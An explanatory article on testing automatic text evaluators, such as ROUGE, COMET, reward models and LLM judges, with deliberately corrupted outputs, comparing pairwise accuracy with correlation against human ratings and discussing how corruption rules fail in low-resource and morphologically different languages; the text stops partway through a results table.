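# Testing automatic evaluators with corrupted outputs, and why some score below chance in low-resource languages

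## Automatic evaluators and why they need testing in each language

An automatic evaluator is a program that judges the quality of text, usually text written by another program. Developers of translation systems, summarisers and chatbots use evaluators because human raters are slow and expensive, and because a team may want to check thousands of outputs every time it changes its system. The results help companies decide which system to release, and some training methods use them to teach a model what to write. If the evaluator judges badly, the team may see good scores and not realise there is a problem.

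So evaluators need testing too. One way is to damage a good text on purpose and check whether the evaluator scores the original above the damaged copy. This requires no human ratings, which makes it attractive in languages where raters are hard to find. Evaluators also tend to be weaker in those languages.

### Four kinds of evaluator

Overlap metrics, the oldest automatic evaluators still in wide use, compare an output with a reference, a text that a person wrote for the same task. ROUGE, a standard metric for summaries, counts how many of the reference's words, or runs of words, appear in the output. Suppose the reference is "The river flooded the village on Monday". The faithful paraphrase "On Monday the river swamped the village" contains three of the reference's six pairs of neighbouring words. "The village flooded the river on Monday" contains four, so it scores higher even though it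 reverses the meaning. *How Reliable is Multilingual LLM-as-a-Judge?* (Fu and Liu, 2025) identifies this reliance on human references and literal matching as the main limitation of such metrics. *METAL* (Hada, Gumma and colleagues, 2024) adds that ROUGE gives too much weight to length and that references cost money to collect.

A learned metric replaces the counting with a neural network. The best-known example, COMET, comes from machine translation. Its developers trained it on translations that people had scored, and it predicts the score a person would give a new one. COMET is built on a language model that covers some languages better than others, and at least in the well-covered ones it can detect that "swamped" is close to "flooded". *Déjà Vu* (Kreutzer, Briakou and colleagues, 2025) warns that the choice between an overlap metric and a learned one depends heavily on the language and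 the subject matter.

To train a chatbot with a reward model, developers first have people rank several replies to the same prompt. They train the reward model to predict those rankings, then use its scores to train the chatbot to give better replies. *ChatGPT Beyond English* (Lai, Ngo and colleagues, 2023) describes this procedure for ChatGPT. Most tests of reward models have used English. *M-RewardBench* (2024), a benchmark in 23 languages, found a significant gap in reward models' performance between English and other languages.

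The fourth kind is the LLM judge, a large language model (LLM), the type of system behind chatbots, prompted to evaluate text. It needs no special training. In *Exploring the Multilingual NLG Evaluation Abilities of LLM-Based Evaluators*, Chang, Gao and colleagues (2025) gave each model the original instruction, the response, and a description of what each score from 1 to 5 means, and asked for a single whole number. They were surprised to find that adding a reference answer made most of the ten models they tested agree less with human scores.

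### Scoring one output or choosing between two

ROUGE, COMET and most reward models score each output separately. An LLM judge can do the same, or it can compare two outputs and choose between them. In *BabelJudge* (KC, 2026), for example, the judge sees two responses to the same prompt and must answer "A", "B" or "tie".

The difference matters when testing an evaluator. Any scorer can act as a chooser by scoring two outputs separately and comparing the numbers. But a five-point scale is coarse, so a good text and a slightly damaged copy may both score 4. A judge that sees both texts together is more likely to notice a small difference, but its answer may depend on which text came first. KC therefore presents every pair twice, the second time in reverse order.

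### Checking the evaluator against people

Researchers call the testing of evaluators meta-evaluation, which Kreutzer and colleagues describe as "the evaluation of evaluations". They usually compare an evaluator's verdicts on a set of outputs with human judgments of the same outputs. Machine translation researchers have run a shared competition of this kind since 2007.

What they most often report is a correlation coefficient, a number between −1 and 1 that expresses how closely the evaluator's scores follow the human ones. At 1 the two agree perfectly, around 0 they have no relation of the kind the coefficient measures, and below 0 the evaluator tends to favour what people mark down. Three coefficients are common:

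- Pearson's coefficient measures how close the two sets of scores come to lying on a straight line, so the size of the gaps between scores matters.
- Spearman's does the same with ranks in place of scores, so only the order matters.
- Kendall's takes every possible pair of outputs and asks whether the evaluator and the people put the two in the same order. With no ties, it is the share of pairs in agreement minus the share in disagreement.

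If people rate four outputs 1, 2, 3 and 4, and an evaluator scores them 10, 11, 12 and 90, both rank the outputs in the same order. Spearman's and Kendall's coefficients are therefore both 1, but Pearson's is only about 0.79 because the last score is far above the others. If the evaluator swaps the middle two scores, five of the six pairs of outputs are still in the same order as in the human ratings, and Kendall's coefficient falls to 0.67.

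Collecting human ratings is the most laborious part of testing an evaluator. Hada and colleagues assembled 1,000 summaries, 100 in each of ten languages, and had GPT-4 write some of them badly so that quality would vary. Three trained native speakers rated every summary on five criteria, including whether it sounds natural and whether it invents facts, which made 15,000 ratings for one task. The researchers then compared three LLM judges with the human raters, using a measure of agreement instead of a correlation. GPT-4 with detailed instructions came closest to the human raters in most cases, GPT-3.5-Turbo did poorly, and the results varied considerably by language.

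Other studies have found the same variation. Chang and colleagues computed Pearson correlations in seven languages on 500 matched items per language. Each of their ten judges had its highest correlation in English, French or German and its lowest in Telugu or Bengali. For Llama-3.1-70B, the correlation was 0.71 in English and 0.49 in Telugu. These models date from 2024 or earlier, and current ones may well do better, but nobody can infer a judge's correlation in Telugu from its correlation in English.

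The best judge also varies by language. Kreutzer and colleagues compared the choices of four LLM judges with those of human users in 18 languages. GPT-4o agreed most with users in six languages, Command A in another six, GPT-4-Turbo in five and Aya Expanse 32B in one. A team that picks its judge using English data could easily pick the wrong one for other languages.

Fu and Liu isolated the effect of language more directly. They gave five judges parallel versions, in different languages, of answers already known to be correct, so a sound judge should have accepted every one. Instead, verdicts on the same content varied between languages. The average Fleiss' kappa over 25 languages was about 0.3, where 1 is complete agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance.

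### What counts as a low-resource language

Researchers usually attribute such gaps to a shortage of data. A low-resource language has little text available for training models. There is no agreed definition of "little", but two measures are common.

The first comes from *The State and Fate of Linguistic Diversity and Inclusion* (Joshi, Santy and colleagues, 2020), which sorts languages into six classes, numbered 0 to 5. The classes depend on how many labelled datasets (text annotated for a task) two large catalogues list for the language and how many Wikipedia pages it has, as a proxy for ordinary text. Class 0 contains 2,191 languages, 88% of the total, with virtually no data of either kind. Class 5 contains seven, including English, Spanish and Japanese. Class 3 is harder to categorise as low-resource or not, because its languages, such as Indonesian and Hebrew, have a strong web presence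 but few labelled datasets. *MTQ-Eval* (Pokharel and Agrawal, 2025) counts only classes 0 to 2 as low-resource, while other researchers include class 3.

The second measure is a language's share of training text. Lai and colleagues used Common Crawl, an archive of web pages that supplied most of the training data for GPT-3. They classed a language as high-resource if it made up more than 1% of the archive, medium if between 0.1% and 1%, low if between 0.01% and 0.1%, and extremely low if less than that. In the 2023 figures, English had 46%, Telugu 0.018% and Swahili 0.008%. English is still by far the most common language on the web. W3Techs (2026) found it on 49.7% of websites whose language it could identify, followed by Spanish at 6.1%, though a count of websites is only a rough guide to what goes into a model.

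Some researchers go by number of speakers, which can give quite different answers from going by the amount of online text. Hindi had about 600 million speakers but 0.16% of Common Crawl, while Swedish had 13 million and 0.70%. *Cultural Fidelity in Large-Language Models* (2024) combines the two measures. It divides a language's share of online content by its speakers' share of the world's population and sets the cutoff at 0.1. *Building Better* (2024) surveyed people who work on languages with scarce data and sorted the languages they named into high-resource and "mid- to low-resource" groups. Usage varies so much that *The Zeno's Paradox of ‘Low-Resource’ Languages* (2024) catalogues the criteria that papers give for using the label.

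Arabic, Hindi and Turkish show how much depends on the choice:

| Language | Class (0–5) | Share of Common Crawl, 2023 | How other studies label it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arabic | 5 | 0.67% (medium) | low in Fu and Liu; high in *Building Better*, for Modern Standard Arabic |
| Hindi | 4 | 0.16% (medium) | low in Chang and colleagues and in *Cultural Fidelity in Large-Language Models* |
| Turkish | 4 | 0.84% (medium) | high in *Cultural Fidelity in Large-Language Models*; mid to low in *Building Better* |

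A claim that evaluators fail "in low-resource languages" therefore means little until one knows which languages the study put in that group.

### How often researchers check their judges

A 2026 survey started with 650 papers mentioning LLM judges in the ACL Anthology, the main archive of computational linguistics papers. Only 33 of them used a judge to evaluate text in a multilingual or low-resource setting. Of those 33, 19 included at least one low-resource language if the term covers classes 0 to 3, and 13 did if it covers only classes 0 to 2.

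Of the 33 papers, 23 compared the judge with human ratings, or with labels fixed in advance as correct, in at least one of the languages where they used it. Only 15 of these made the comparison in every language, while three checked a subset and two checked English alone. The other three reported one overall figure without saying which languages it included. In one of the English-only papers, the judge evaluated dialogue in five languages. Its developers checked it in English, where it was least likely to fail, because they already had a set of human ratings in English.

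Ten papers remain. Two, including Fu and Liu, measured only whether the judge was consistent with itself, which in their case was the point of the study. The other eight did not check the judge against human ratings or gold-standard data. Three of these judged text in low-resource languages: one in Nepali, one in Yorùbá, and one in 18 languages including Telugu and Swahili. A fourth used GPT-4 to judge Arabic and relied on a figure of about 85% agreement with people, which earlier researchers had measured in English.

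Some of this is due to limited resources rather than carelessness. Native speakers with the time and training to rate hundreds of texts can be hard to recruit, and a small research group may have no budget for them. Such a group can still test an evaluator on damaged texts, which doesn't require raters.

Pokharel and Agrawal worked this way in 115 languages. They took passages that human translators had produced and swapped a few words in each, between three and six. One of their English examples is a passage about red tide, a bloom of toxic algae. It contains this sentence:

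> The algae produces a neurotoxin that can disable nerves in both humans and fish.

In the corrupted version, "humans" has changed places with a "to" from earlier in the passage:

> The algae produces a neurotoxin that can disable nerves in both to and fish.

Other words moved as well, most of them in the last sentence. GPT-4o gave the whole original passage a 4 and the whole corrupted passage a 2 on a scale of 1 to 5. The order is right, and we can tell that without a human rating, although it is debatable whether the original deserved a 5. An evaluator's pairwise accuracy is the share of such pairs that it ranks correctly.

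## When to use corrupted pairs instead of correlation with human ratings

Corrupted pairs are the better choice when a team has no human ratings in a language and wants to know whether an evaluator can detect damage at all. If the team has raters and needs to know whether the evaluator's scores agree with theirs on ordinary outputs, including outputs that differ only slightly, correlation is better. An evaluator can do well on one test and badly on the other.

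### How to calculate pairwise accuracy

The formal definition here follows Deviyani and Diaz (2025), in *Contextual Metric Meta-Evaluation by Measuring Local Metric Accuracy*. Take an input x, such as a sentence to translate, and an output y. A corruption function turns y into a damaged version, y′. The evaluator gives the two versions the scores s(x, y) and s(x, y′). A pair counts as 1 if the original has the higher score and as 0 if it does not, and accuracy is the mean of these ones and zeros over n pairs:

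> accuracy = (1/n) × Σ 1[s(x, y) > s(x, y′)]

The indicator 1[…] equals 1 when the statement inside the brackets is true and 0 otherwise. If an evaluator scores 170 of 200 originals above their corrupted versions, its accuracy is 85%. A tie counts as a failure under this formula, though other rules are possible. When some inputs have more pairs than others, Deviyani and Diaz average within each input and then across inputs, so that every input has the same weight.

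The definition assumes that the corruption lowers the true quality of the output with high probability. True quality is the score an ideal evaluator would give, which nobody can observe. This assumption replaces the human ratings that a correlation study uses as its reference. If it fails for some pairs, the measured accuracy is also wrong. For example, if 10 of 100 corruptions improve the text, a perfect evaluator would prefer the corrupted version in those ten cases and score only 90%.

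A corruption can easily fail to make an output worse. One of Deviyani and Diaz's corruptions replaces a word with a synonym, and their example changes "did not like the cake" to "did not enjoy the cake", which is hardly worse. They acknowledge that they cannot guarantee that quality drops for every output.

### Why each original is compared only with its own corrupted version

Suppose an evaluator scores four original summaries 2, 3, 4 and 5, and their corrupted versions 1, 2, 3 and 4. Every original scores higher than its own corrupted version, so accuracy is 100%.

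Pooling all eight scores and labeling the originals 1 and the corrupted versions 0 gives a Pearson correlation of only about 0.41 between score and label. The evaluator looks weak by this measure, although it scored every original higher than its corrupted version.

The correlation is low because some summaries score higher than others, whether or not they are damaged. The squared distances of the eight scores from their mean of 3 add up to 12. Differences between summaries account for 10 of that and the damage for 2, so the damage explains a sixth of the variation, and the correlation is the square root of a sixth, or 0.41. If we subtract each summary's average from its two scores, every original becomes +0.5 and every corrupted version −0.5, and the correlation rises to 1. If we instead spread the scores out, with originals at 2, 12, 22 and 32 and corrupted versions one point lower, accuracy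 stays at 100% but the correlation falls to about 0.04.

Pooling also adds comparisons with no known answer. Pairing each of the four originals with each of the four corrupted versions gives 16 comparisons, and 12 of them are between different summaries. For example, the original that scored 2 ranks below the corrupted version that scored 4. That ranking may be correct, since a good summary with one small error can be better than a bad summary with no added errors.

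The same problem affects correlations with human ratings. In *Guardians of the Machine Translation Meta-Evaluation*, Perrella, Proietti and colleagues (2024) trained a metric whose only input is the source sentence, so it gives every translation of that sentence the same score. When they pooled all the Chinese–English translations from a 2023 competition, this metric still ranked fourth by Pearson's correlation, while COMET ranked ninth. Some sentences are harder to translate than others, and the metric had presumably learned to recognise them. When the researchers calculated the correlation separately for each source sentence and averaged the results, the metric tied for last with a random baseline.

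In *Don't Sweat the Small Stuff*, DiIanni and Deutsch (2025) reproduced the effect artificially. For each source sentence, they added one random amount to the human scores of all its translations, which left the order of those translations unchanged. Of the four statistics they tested, only the pooled Pearson correlation got worse.

Corrupted pairs are already grouped by input, and researchers with human ratings can avoid the problem by grouping outputs the same way. Comparing outputs for the same input also makes estimates more precise. In *Which Metrics Save the Most Human Annotation?*, Gao, Sicilia and Shi (2026) calculated that if people rate two translation systems on different inputs instead of the same ones, the variance of the estimated gap between the systems rises by 16% to 181% on average, depending on the dataset.

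Pairing also helps when comparing an evaluator across languages. If it scores everything in one language half a point higher than in another, the extra half point applies to both members of a pair and cancels out. *Lower-Resource, Higher Scores* (2026) tested this with pairs of accepted and rejected replies rather than corrupted pairs. Scores for single replies shifted a lot with language, but accuracy on pairs varied much less. On chat replies, the accuracy of each of four LLM judges varied by at most about five percentage points across English, Russian and Italian. One reward model fell from 97% in English to 89% in Italian, so not every difference cancels. These results also come only from languages with plenty of text.

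### An older meaning of "pairwise accuracy"

In machine translation research, "pairwise accuracy" usually means something else. Kocmi, Federmann and colleagues (2021), in *To Ship or Not to Ship*, wanted to know how far a team could trust a metric to tell it which of two translation systems was better. For each pair of systems, they checked whether the metric put the two in the same order as the average human rating:

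> accuracy = system pairs in the same order ÷ all system pairs

One study used 2.3 million human ratings of single sentences to compare 3,344 pairs of translation systems. COMET agreed with the human raters about which system was better in 83.4% of pairs, and BLEU, an overlap metric, agreed in 74.6%.

When an evaluator is tested against human ratings, raters determine the right answer and the comparison is between whole systems. With corrupted pairs, the comparison is between two versions of one text, and the right answer is set by how the researcher built the pair. We therefore can't infer anything about an evaluator's accuracy on one test from an accuracy of 83% on the other.

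Both kinds do have the same simple relation to Kendall's coefficient, usually written τ (tau). Without ties, τ is the share of comparisons in agreement, A, minus the share in disagreement, 1 − A:

> τ = A − (1 − A) = 2A − 1

Thompson, Mathur and colleagues (2024) derive the formula τ = 2 × accuracy − 1 for pairs of systems in *Improving Statistical Significance in Human Evaluation of Automatic Metrics*. COMET's accuracy of 83.4% therefore corresponds to a τ of about 0.67. The formula also holds for corrupted pairs if τ counts only the comparisons within pairs. An accuracy of 100% gives a τ of 1, 50% gives 0, and 30% gives −0.4.

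*Ties Matter* (Deutsch, Foster and Freitag, 2023) later refined the older measure by applying it to individual translations and giving metrics credit for correctly predicting a tie. Credit for ties matters because human scores were equal for 53% of the English–German pairs in the paper's data.

Thompson and colleagues' "soft pairwise accuracy" takes confidence into account. It uses a p-value that is near 0 when the first system is clearly ahead, near 0.5 when the two are level and near 1 when the first is clearly behind. Each pair of systems contributes 1 minus the gap between the human p-value and the metric's. If the human p-value is 0.02 and the metric's is 0.40, both put the same system ahead, so ordinary pairwise accuracy gives full credit. The soft version gives 0.62 because that system's lead is far less certain under the metric. If the metric's p-value is 0.60, it puts the wrong system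 slightly ahead, and the pair gets 0.42 instead of 0.

The organisers of the main annual competition for translation metrics adopted the soft version in 2024. Gao and colleagues call it a heuristic because a p-value does not measure how much better one system is than another.

### What corrupted pairs save

Using corrupted pairs saves the work of collecting human ratings. *A Critical Look at Meta-evaluating Summarisation Evaluation Metrics* (Dai, Karimi and Fang, 2024) describes a team that got 7,000 ratings in one day from five crowd workers, then needed about ten days to get 4,200 from three students. Crowd ratings are quicker to collect but often less reliable.

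Human ratings are also noisy. Wei and Jia (2021), in *The statistical advantage of automatic NLG metrics at the system level*, note that even a metric that predicted true quality exactly would not correlate perfectly with a finite set of human ratings, and that nobody knows the highest achievable correlation. In their simulations with translation data, the raters' verdict on which of two systems was better was wrong about 5% of the time. A correlation of 0.5 in Telugu could therefore reflect a weak evaluator, inconsistent raters or both. Corrupted pairs are noisy too, because some corruptions don't make the text worse, but a speaker of the language can estimate how often that happens by reading a sample.

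Corrupted pairs also don't require a shared rating scale. Some raters are stricter than others, and different people usually rate Telugu and French, so a 4 may not mean the same thing in both languages. Metrics have the same problem. Kocmi and colleagues found that COMET's scores covered different ranges in different language pairs, so they counted correct decisions instead of using Pearson's or Spearman's correlation.

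A few extreme cases can also distort a correlation. *Tangled up in BLEU* (Mathur, Baldwin and Cohn, 2020) re-examined a 2019 competition in which a metric called YiSi-2 had a correlation of 0.92 with human ratings of 22 English–German systems. Removing two unusual systems lowered the correlation to −0.01. YiSi-2 could distinguish a very bad system from the rest, which was enough to make its overall correlation high. For English–Russian, removing one system changed its correlation from −0.77 to 0.13.

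Correlations are also unstable when the systems are close in quality. In the German–English data, BLEU agreed perfectly with people on the systems ranked second to fifth, but its correlation was −1 for the top four, even though the two groups share three systems. In a test with 200 corrupted pairs, one pair can change accuracy by at most half a percentage point, however extreme its scores are.

### What corrupted pairs give up

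The drawback of this protection against extreme scores is that accuracy doesn't measure how much lower an evaluator scores the corrupted output. An evaluator that deducts one point for a missing comma and one for a reversed meaning gets full marks on both pairs. This matters to a developer who wants to use the scores themselves, for instance to train a chatbot.

DiIanni and Deutsch showed that pairwise accuracy can lose much of the information about how serious errors are. For each type of translation error, they built an artificial metric that detected that type perfectly and nothing else. They then tested whether a meta-evaluation would give higher marks to the metrics that caught more serious types. With Deutsch and colleagues' version of pairwise accuracy, the rank correlation between a metric's mark and the seriousness of its error type was only 0.30. With a statistic that used the size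 of the score gaps between translations of the same sentence, it was 0.74. A team without raters can't use that statistic because it requires human scores, but it can at least report accuracy separately for mild and severe damage.

The errors in corrupted pairs are also artificial. Deviyani and Diaz concede that a very good translation system is unlikely to leave out a word, so a metric that detects omitted words may still miss the mistakes such a system makes. The choice of corruption matters because swapping two words mostly makes a text less fluent, whereas changing a date leaves it fluent but wrong.

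Using human ratings still involves some choice of this kind. Shayegh, Peter and colleagues (2025), in *Feeding Two Birds or Favoring One?*, examined five sets of translations and found that in 26% to 33% of system pairs, one system was better at keeping the meaning and the other was more fluent. Which metrics ranked highest depended partly on which systems the organisers had included.

The most serious limitation of corrupted pairs is that they don't test whether an evaluator can compare two good outputs, which is often what a team needs it to do. In Kocmi and colleagues' results, COMET's accuracy was 96.5% on the 1,717 system pairs where the human ratings showed a statistically significant difference, but its overall accuracy of 83.4% implies that it was right on only about 70% of the remaining pairs. The same calculation gives about 60% for BLEU. Some of those apparent mistakes must be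 due to noise in the ratings, but a metric that is excellent at telling good outputs from bad ones can still be much less useful for telling good outputs from slightly better ones.

A tie is also never the correct answer for a corrupted pair. In Deutsch and colleagues' English–German data, raters found no errors in either translation in 40% of the pairs. A judge that never declared a tie would be wrong about all of these pairs, and a test with corrupted pairs would not reveal it.

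It is therefore unclear how well the results carry over to human preferences. *LLM as a Meta-Judge* (2026) found that validation with synthetic data ranked metrics much as human ratings did on some tasks, but the agreement was less consistent in summarisation and translation.

A team that can afford a few human ratings can combine them with an automatic evaluator's scores. Gao and colleagues had people rate a small sample of outputs, scored a much larger sample with a metric, and used the small sample to correct the metric's bias. When they relied on one LLM-based metric alone, their 95% confidence intervals contained the true gap between two systems only about 30% of the time. With the correction, the intervals contained it close to 95% of the time and were narrower than those from the human ratings alone.

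The share of ratings this saves is roughly the square of the correlation between the metric's score differences and the human ones. A correlation of 0.6 saves about 36%, and so does a correlation of −0.6, because the value is squared. An evaluator that reliably favours the worse output is therefore still informative, provided there are enough human ratings to determine the sign of the correlation.

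### How accuracy changes with the texts

Deviyani and Diaz tried the method on three tasks. For translation, they tested 14 metrics on more than 150,000 outputs from 62 systems, in English–Russian, English–German and Chinese–English. For speech recognition, they tested five metrics, most of which count wrong words or letters, on more than 33,000 transcripts from six models. For ranking, they used lists of 100 films from each of 21 recommendation algorithms.

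Each translation and transcript was corrupted in four ways, chosen at random from a longer list that included deleting a word, inserting one, swapping two and asking a language model to introduce small errors. The film lists were corrupted only by swapping several items.

The test uses four corruptions because a single one can give absurd results. ROUGE-1 counts single words regardless of their order, so if the only corruption is to swap two words, the original and the corrupted version get the same score, and ROUGE-1 has an accuracy of 0%. Deviyani and Diaz also imagine a metric that only measures length. It gets 100% if the corruption is to delete a word and 0% if it is to insert one. With deletion, insertion and swapping together it gets 33%, which shows that it is a bad metric. Mixing corruptions makes the overall accuracy depend less on any one of them, but each is still worth reporting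 separately, because an average of 33% doesn't show why the metric failed.

In all three tasks, every metric's accuracy varied more than chance would explain between subsets of the data, such as the outputs of different systems or recordings of different speakers. With so many outputs, even small differences are statistically significant, so the size of the variation is more informative than its significance. In translation, COMET's accuracy was evidently much steadier across systems than that of BLEURT, another learned metric. The test statistic for differences between systems was 703 for COMET and 19,875 for BLEURT, where chance alone would give about 61.

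The order of the metrics changed from subset to subset in translation and ranking, but there was little sign of this in speech recognition. Deviyani and Diaz suggest this is because a recording usually has one correct transcript and the five metrics measure much the same thing.

An overall average can hide such differences. In their made-up example, one metric has accuracies of 90%, 90% and 30% in three settings, and another has 70% in all three, so both average 70%. If the settings were languages, the first metric would be a poor choice for anyone working in the third language.

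Accuracy also depended on how good the originals were. In English–German it rose almost linearly with the human rating of the original translation, and the other two language pairs showed a similar trend. Deviyani and Diaz take this as evidence that current metrics have trouble telling bad translations apart. Another explanation they give is that a bad output is hard to make demonstrably worse. The clearest case is an algorithm that recommended films at random, where all the metrics were worse at telling originals from corrupted versions. Swapping items in a random list produces another random list, which on average is no worse, so the test's assumption that corruption lowers quality fails and even a perfect metric would do badly.

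Translation systems and chatbots tend to produce worse text in low-resource languages. If a researcher corrupts machine outputs in French and Telugu and finds lower accuracy in Telugu, the evaluator may be weaker in Telugu, or the original Telugu outputs may have been poor. Starting from human translations, as Pokharel and Agrawal did in 115 languages, makes the second explanation less likely.

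## Making corrupted versions that are really worse

Building a test from corrupted pairs involves choosing the originals, choosing how to damage them, applying the damage and checking the result. A mistake at any step can leave some of the "corrupted" texts as good as their originals. The risk is higher in low-resource languages because most of the rules and software for damaging text come from work on English and a few other well-covered languages.

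### Choosing the originals

The best texts to corrupt are well-written ones by native speakers. Machine translations are a poor choice because they may already contain the kind of error the researcher wants to add. For example, if a translation system has wrongly inserted a "not", a rule that removes negation will repair the sentence.

Translated material can also miss what matters to speakers of the language. *LLM-as-a-Judge & Reward Model*, an anonymous submission to ICLR 2025, introduced a Korean test set, KUDGE. It uses 90 handwritten instructions because existing Korean benchmarks mostly translated or copied an English one and left out Korean culture. The answers came from language models, but the corrupted pairs used only answers that human raters had scored above 4 out of 5. A team that can't find enough native-written text could also use human ratings to select good model-written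 answers.

Professional translations keep the content the same in every language, so if accuracy is lower in Telugu than in French, the topic can't be the reason. But even a careful translation may follow the phrasing of its source. A team could compare languages using translated passages, then check whether the results hold on a smaller set of native texts.

Amrhein, Moghe and Guillou (2022) point out in *ACES* that adding an error to a perfect translation limits the test to outputs with a single error. Many of their pairs therefore contain a flawed translation and a worse one. These pairs are closer to real use, but it is harder to be sure which version is worse.

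### What each type of damage tests

Since at least 1990, researchers have written sentences to expose weaknesses in translation systems. Test sets for metrics came later. Amrhein and colleagues cite early ones that covered negation, swapped numbers, missing words and removed punctuation, but only in high-resource pairs such as English and German. Their own set has 36,476 examples of 68 kinds of error in 146 language pairs.

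The table shows seven types of damage to one sentence, "John said he did not like the cake she baked." The first two corrupted versions come from Deviyani and Diaz, and the others follow common corruption rules.

| Damage | Corrupted version | What it mainly tests |
|---|---|---|
| Swap two words | John he said did not like the cake she baked. | Word order |
| Delete a word | John said he did not like the cake baked. | Grammar and missing content |
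| Use dictionary forms | John say he do not like the cake she bake. | Word endings |
| Replace a name | Peter said he did not like the cake she baked. | Accuracy |
| Remove a negation | John said he did like the cake she baked. | Accuracy |
| Add a false fact | John said he did not like the cake she bought. | Accuracy |
| Insert an irrelevant sentence | John said he did not like the cake she baked. The river flooded the village on Monday. | Relevance |

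Anyone who knows English can see that "John say he do not like the cake" is wrong. But "John said he did like the cake she baked" is a good sentence, and it is worse only as a translation or summary of a text that says the opposite. Without the source, a reference or knowledge of the subject, even a perfect evaluator could only guess whether a text has a changed name, a missing negation or a false fact.

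Random **word shuffling** can break a sentence's grammar, but it can also make a harmless change, such as "dogs and cats" for "cats and dogs", or produce a fluent sentence with a different meaning. Amrhein and colleagues made changes of this last kind by hand in three language pairs. In a sentence that recommends coffee in the morning and chamomile tea at night, for example, they swapped the two drinks.

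**Word deletion** doesn't make a text worse if the word was unnecessary. "He said he was tired" is no worse than "He said that he was tired". Deleting a whole phrase is more reliable. One example in *ACES* removes "to interesting cities on the Danube" from a description of a cruise, which leaves a fluent sentence with less information. Finding phrases requires a parser, a program that analyses sentence structure, and the one the researchers used covered 46 of their languages.

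**Dictionary forms** do nothing to a sentence whose words are already in that form, such as "I like tea".

**Reordering sentences** tests coherence. It works best when a later sentence depends on an earlier one, for instance through "she" or "this", but news summaries often have no such links. In one example from a study of summaries in eight languages, "The center is hosting a charity event. Volunteers are needed." becomes "Volunteers are needed. The center is hosting a charity event." The reordered version reads almost as well as the original.

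**Swapping names** doesn't change a sentence's meaning when the relation works both ways. The same study changes "Joe Biden met Britney Spears at a charity event" to "Britney Spears, former president, met Joe Biden." Swapping the names alone would have kept the meaning, because meeting is mutual. The corrupted version is false only because it also calls Spears a former president.

**Negation** changes the meaning while barely changing the wording, so it is a hard test for overlap metrics. Deviyani and Diaz insert "not" next to a verb, an adjective or an auxiliary such as "did". If the sentence is already negative, this rule can produce "did not not like", which tests grammar more than meaning. They have a separate rule for removing negations.

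**Inserting an irrelevant sentence** makes the text longer, so an evaluator that just prefers shorter texts will pass. A random sentence from another article is usually off-topic enough for any competent judge to notice, so a high score is little evidence that an evaluator can detect subtler lapses of relevance.

### Problems that depend on the language

Shuffling does a lot of damage in English because English relies on word order to show who did what. Many languages use word endings instead. In Turkish, "Ali kitabı okudu" and "Kitabı Ali okudu" both mean "Ali read the book", because the ending -ı marks the book as the thing read. The emphasis changes, but both sentences are correct. Pokharel and Agrawal acknowledge that shuffling may do no noticeable harm in highly inflected languages. They excluded seven of the 122 languages in their source data, including Basque and Japanese, from their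 word-shuffle test, but the remaining 115 still include Turkic languages.

Their program also splits text at spaces, and Japanese and Thai don't put spaces between words. Thai writers use spaces mainly between phrases or sentences, so a program that swaps "words" will move whole phrases. A Chinese passage usually has no spaces, which leaves nothing to swap. The researchers removed Japanese partly for this reason but kept Thai, Lao, Khmer and Chinese. In such languages, low accuracy could mean that many of the corrupted versions were barely damaged. A program that finds word boundaries would solve the problem in languages that have a good one.

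Other rules have similar problems. Deleting the pronoun from the Spanish "ella habló" ("she spoke") leaves a correct sentence, because the ending -ó already marks the past tense and the third person. Adding a separate word for "not" would produce bad Turkish rather than the opposite meaning, because Turkish usually expresses negation inside the verb ("geldi" means "came" and "gelmedi" means "did not come").

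Many languages also lack the software needed to apply corruption rules. Pokharel and Agrawal considered changing verb endings, reversing logical connections and shuffling sentences, but most of their languages had no robust tools for finding verbs, connectives or sentence boundaries. Amrhein and colleagues could change people's names in only 42 language pairs, because they needed a program that recognises names. They could change units of measurement only in English.

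Word lists are often a workable substitute. *ACES*, which covered 70 language pairs, used only month names and their abbreviations to create wrong dates. Deviyani and Diaz used lists of common verbs and adjectives to place negations in German and Russian, even though both languages have good software. A native speaker could write such lists in an afternoon.

Deviyani and Diaz convert sentences to lower case before applying their rules. Anyone who does this must convert the original too, or an evaluator could recognise the original by its capital letters. Spacing and punctuation must also match, because programs often change them when they split a text into words and put it back together.

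### Four corruption rules in eight languages

*Beyond N-Grams* (Mondshine, Paz-Argaman and Tsarfaty, 2025) provides the most detailed example of applying the same kinds of corruption in very different languages. It used corruption to make summaries vary more in quality, because its aim was to correlate metrics with human ratings of the summaries rather than to measure pairwise accuracy.

They chose two languages from each of four types, which differ in how words are built:

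- In isolating languages, most words consist of a single unit of meaning. The study used Chinese and Yorùbá.
- In agglutinative languages, words are strings of units with clear boundaries. The study used Japanese and Turkish.
- In fusional languages, one ending can carry several meanings at once, like the -ó of "habló". The study used Spanish and Ukrainian as mildly fusional languages, and Arabic and Hebrew as highly fusional ones.

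The first language in each pair counted as high-resource and the second as low-resource. The stated cut-off was 0.1% of GPT-3's training data, but the researchers didn't apply it strictly. Arabic counted as high-resource with 0.03%, while Turkish counted as low-resource with 0.06%. The researchers explain that Arabic raters were easier to find and that Arabic had more data than Hebrew.

For each language, GPT-3.5-Turbo and Gemini 1.0 Pro summarised 400 news articles. In an earlier round without corruption, the human ratings had clustered so tightly that there was little variation for a metric to follow. The researchers therefore damaged a third of the summaries, choosing at random whether to harm coherence or completeness. There were two rules for each:

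- For coherence, they replaced words with their dictionary forms ("The athlete be prepare for the championship") and changed the order of sentences that were not next to each other.
- For completeness, they swapped names and inserted an unrelated sentence.

The paper's main text and appendix differ on details, such as whether the dictionary-form rule applied to nouns as well as verbs. The researchers had no program for finding dictionary forms in Chinese, Japanese or Yorùbá, so they deleted random words and replaced conjunctions instead. Their example of a changed conjunction, "Policies however address rising inflation", is hardly damaged. A Spanish summary full of dictionary forms and a Chinese summary with a few missing words may not be equally bad, so comparing pairwise accuracy across languages would be risky with this design.

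Three people rated each summary from 1 to 4 on both criteria, except in Japanese, where the researchers found only one rater. They collected about 20,000 ratings in total. Using a power analysis, which estimates how much data a study needs to detect an effect, they calculated that they needed about 400 samples per language. Earlier studies had used 150 and 90. With 400 samples, a study has an 80% chance of detecting a true correlation of about 0.14 at the usual 5% significance level. Japanese, with 188 annotations, fell well short. The figure of 400 applies to correlations and can't be used for corrupted pairs.

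The correlations between ROUGE-1 and the human ratings were mostly weak:

| Language | Type | Coherence | Completeness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chinese | Isolating | 0.09 | 0.10 |
| Yorùbá | Isolating | 0.12 | 0.11 |
| Japanese | Agglutinative | 0.25 | 0.15 |
| Turkish | Agglutinative | 0.33 | 0.08 |
| Spanish | Mildly fusional | 0.18 | 0.13 |
| Ukrainian | Mildly fusional | 0.09 | 0.15 |
| Arabic | Highly fusional | 0.10 | 0.14 |
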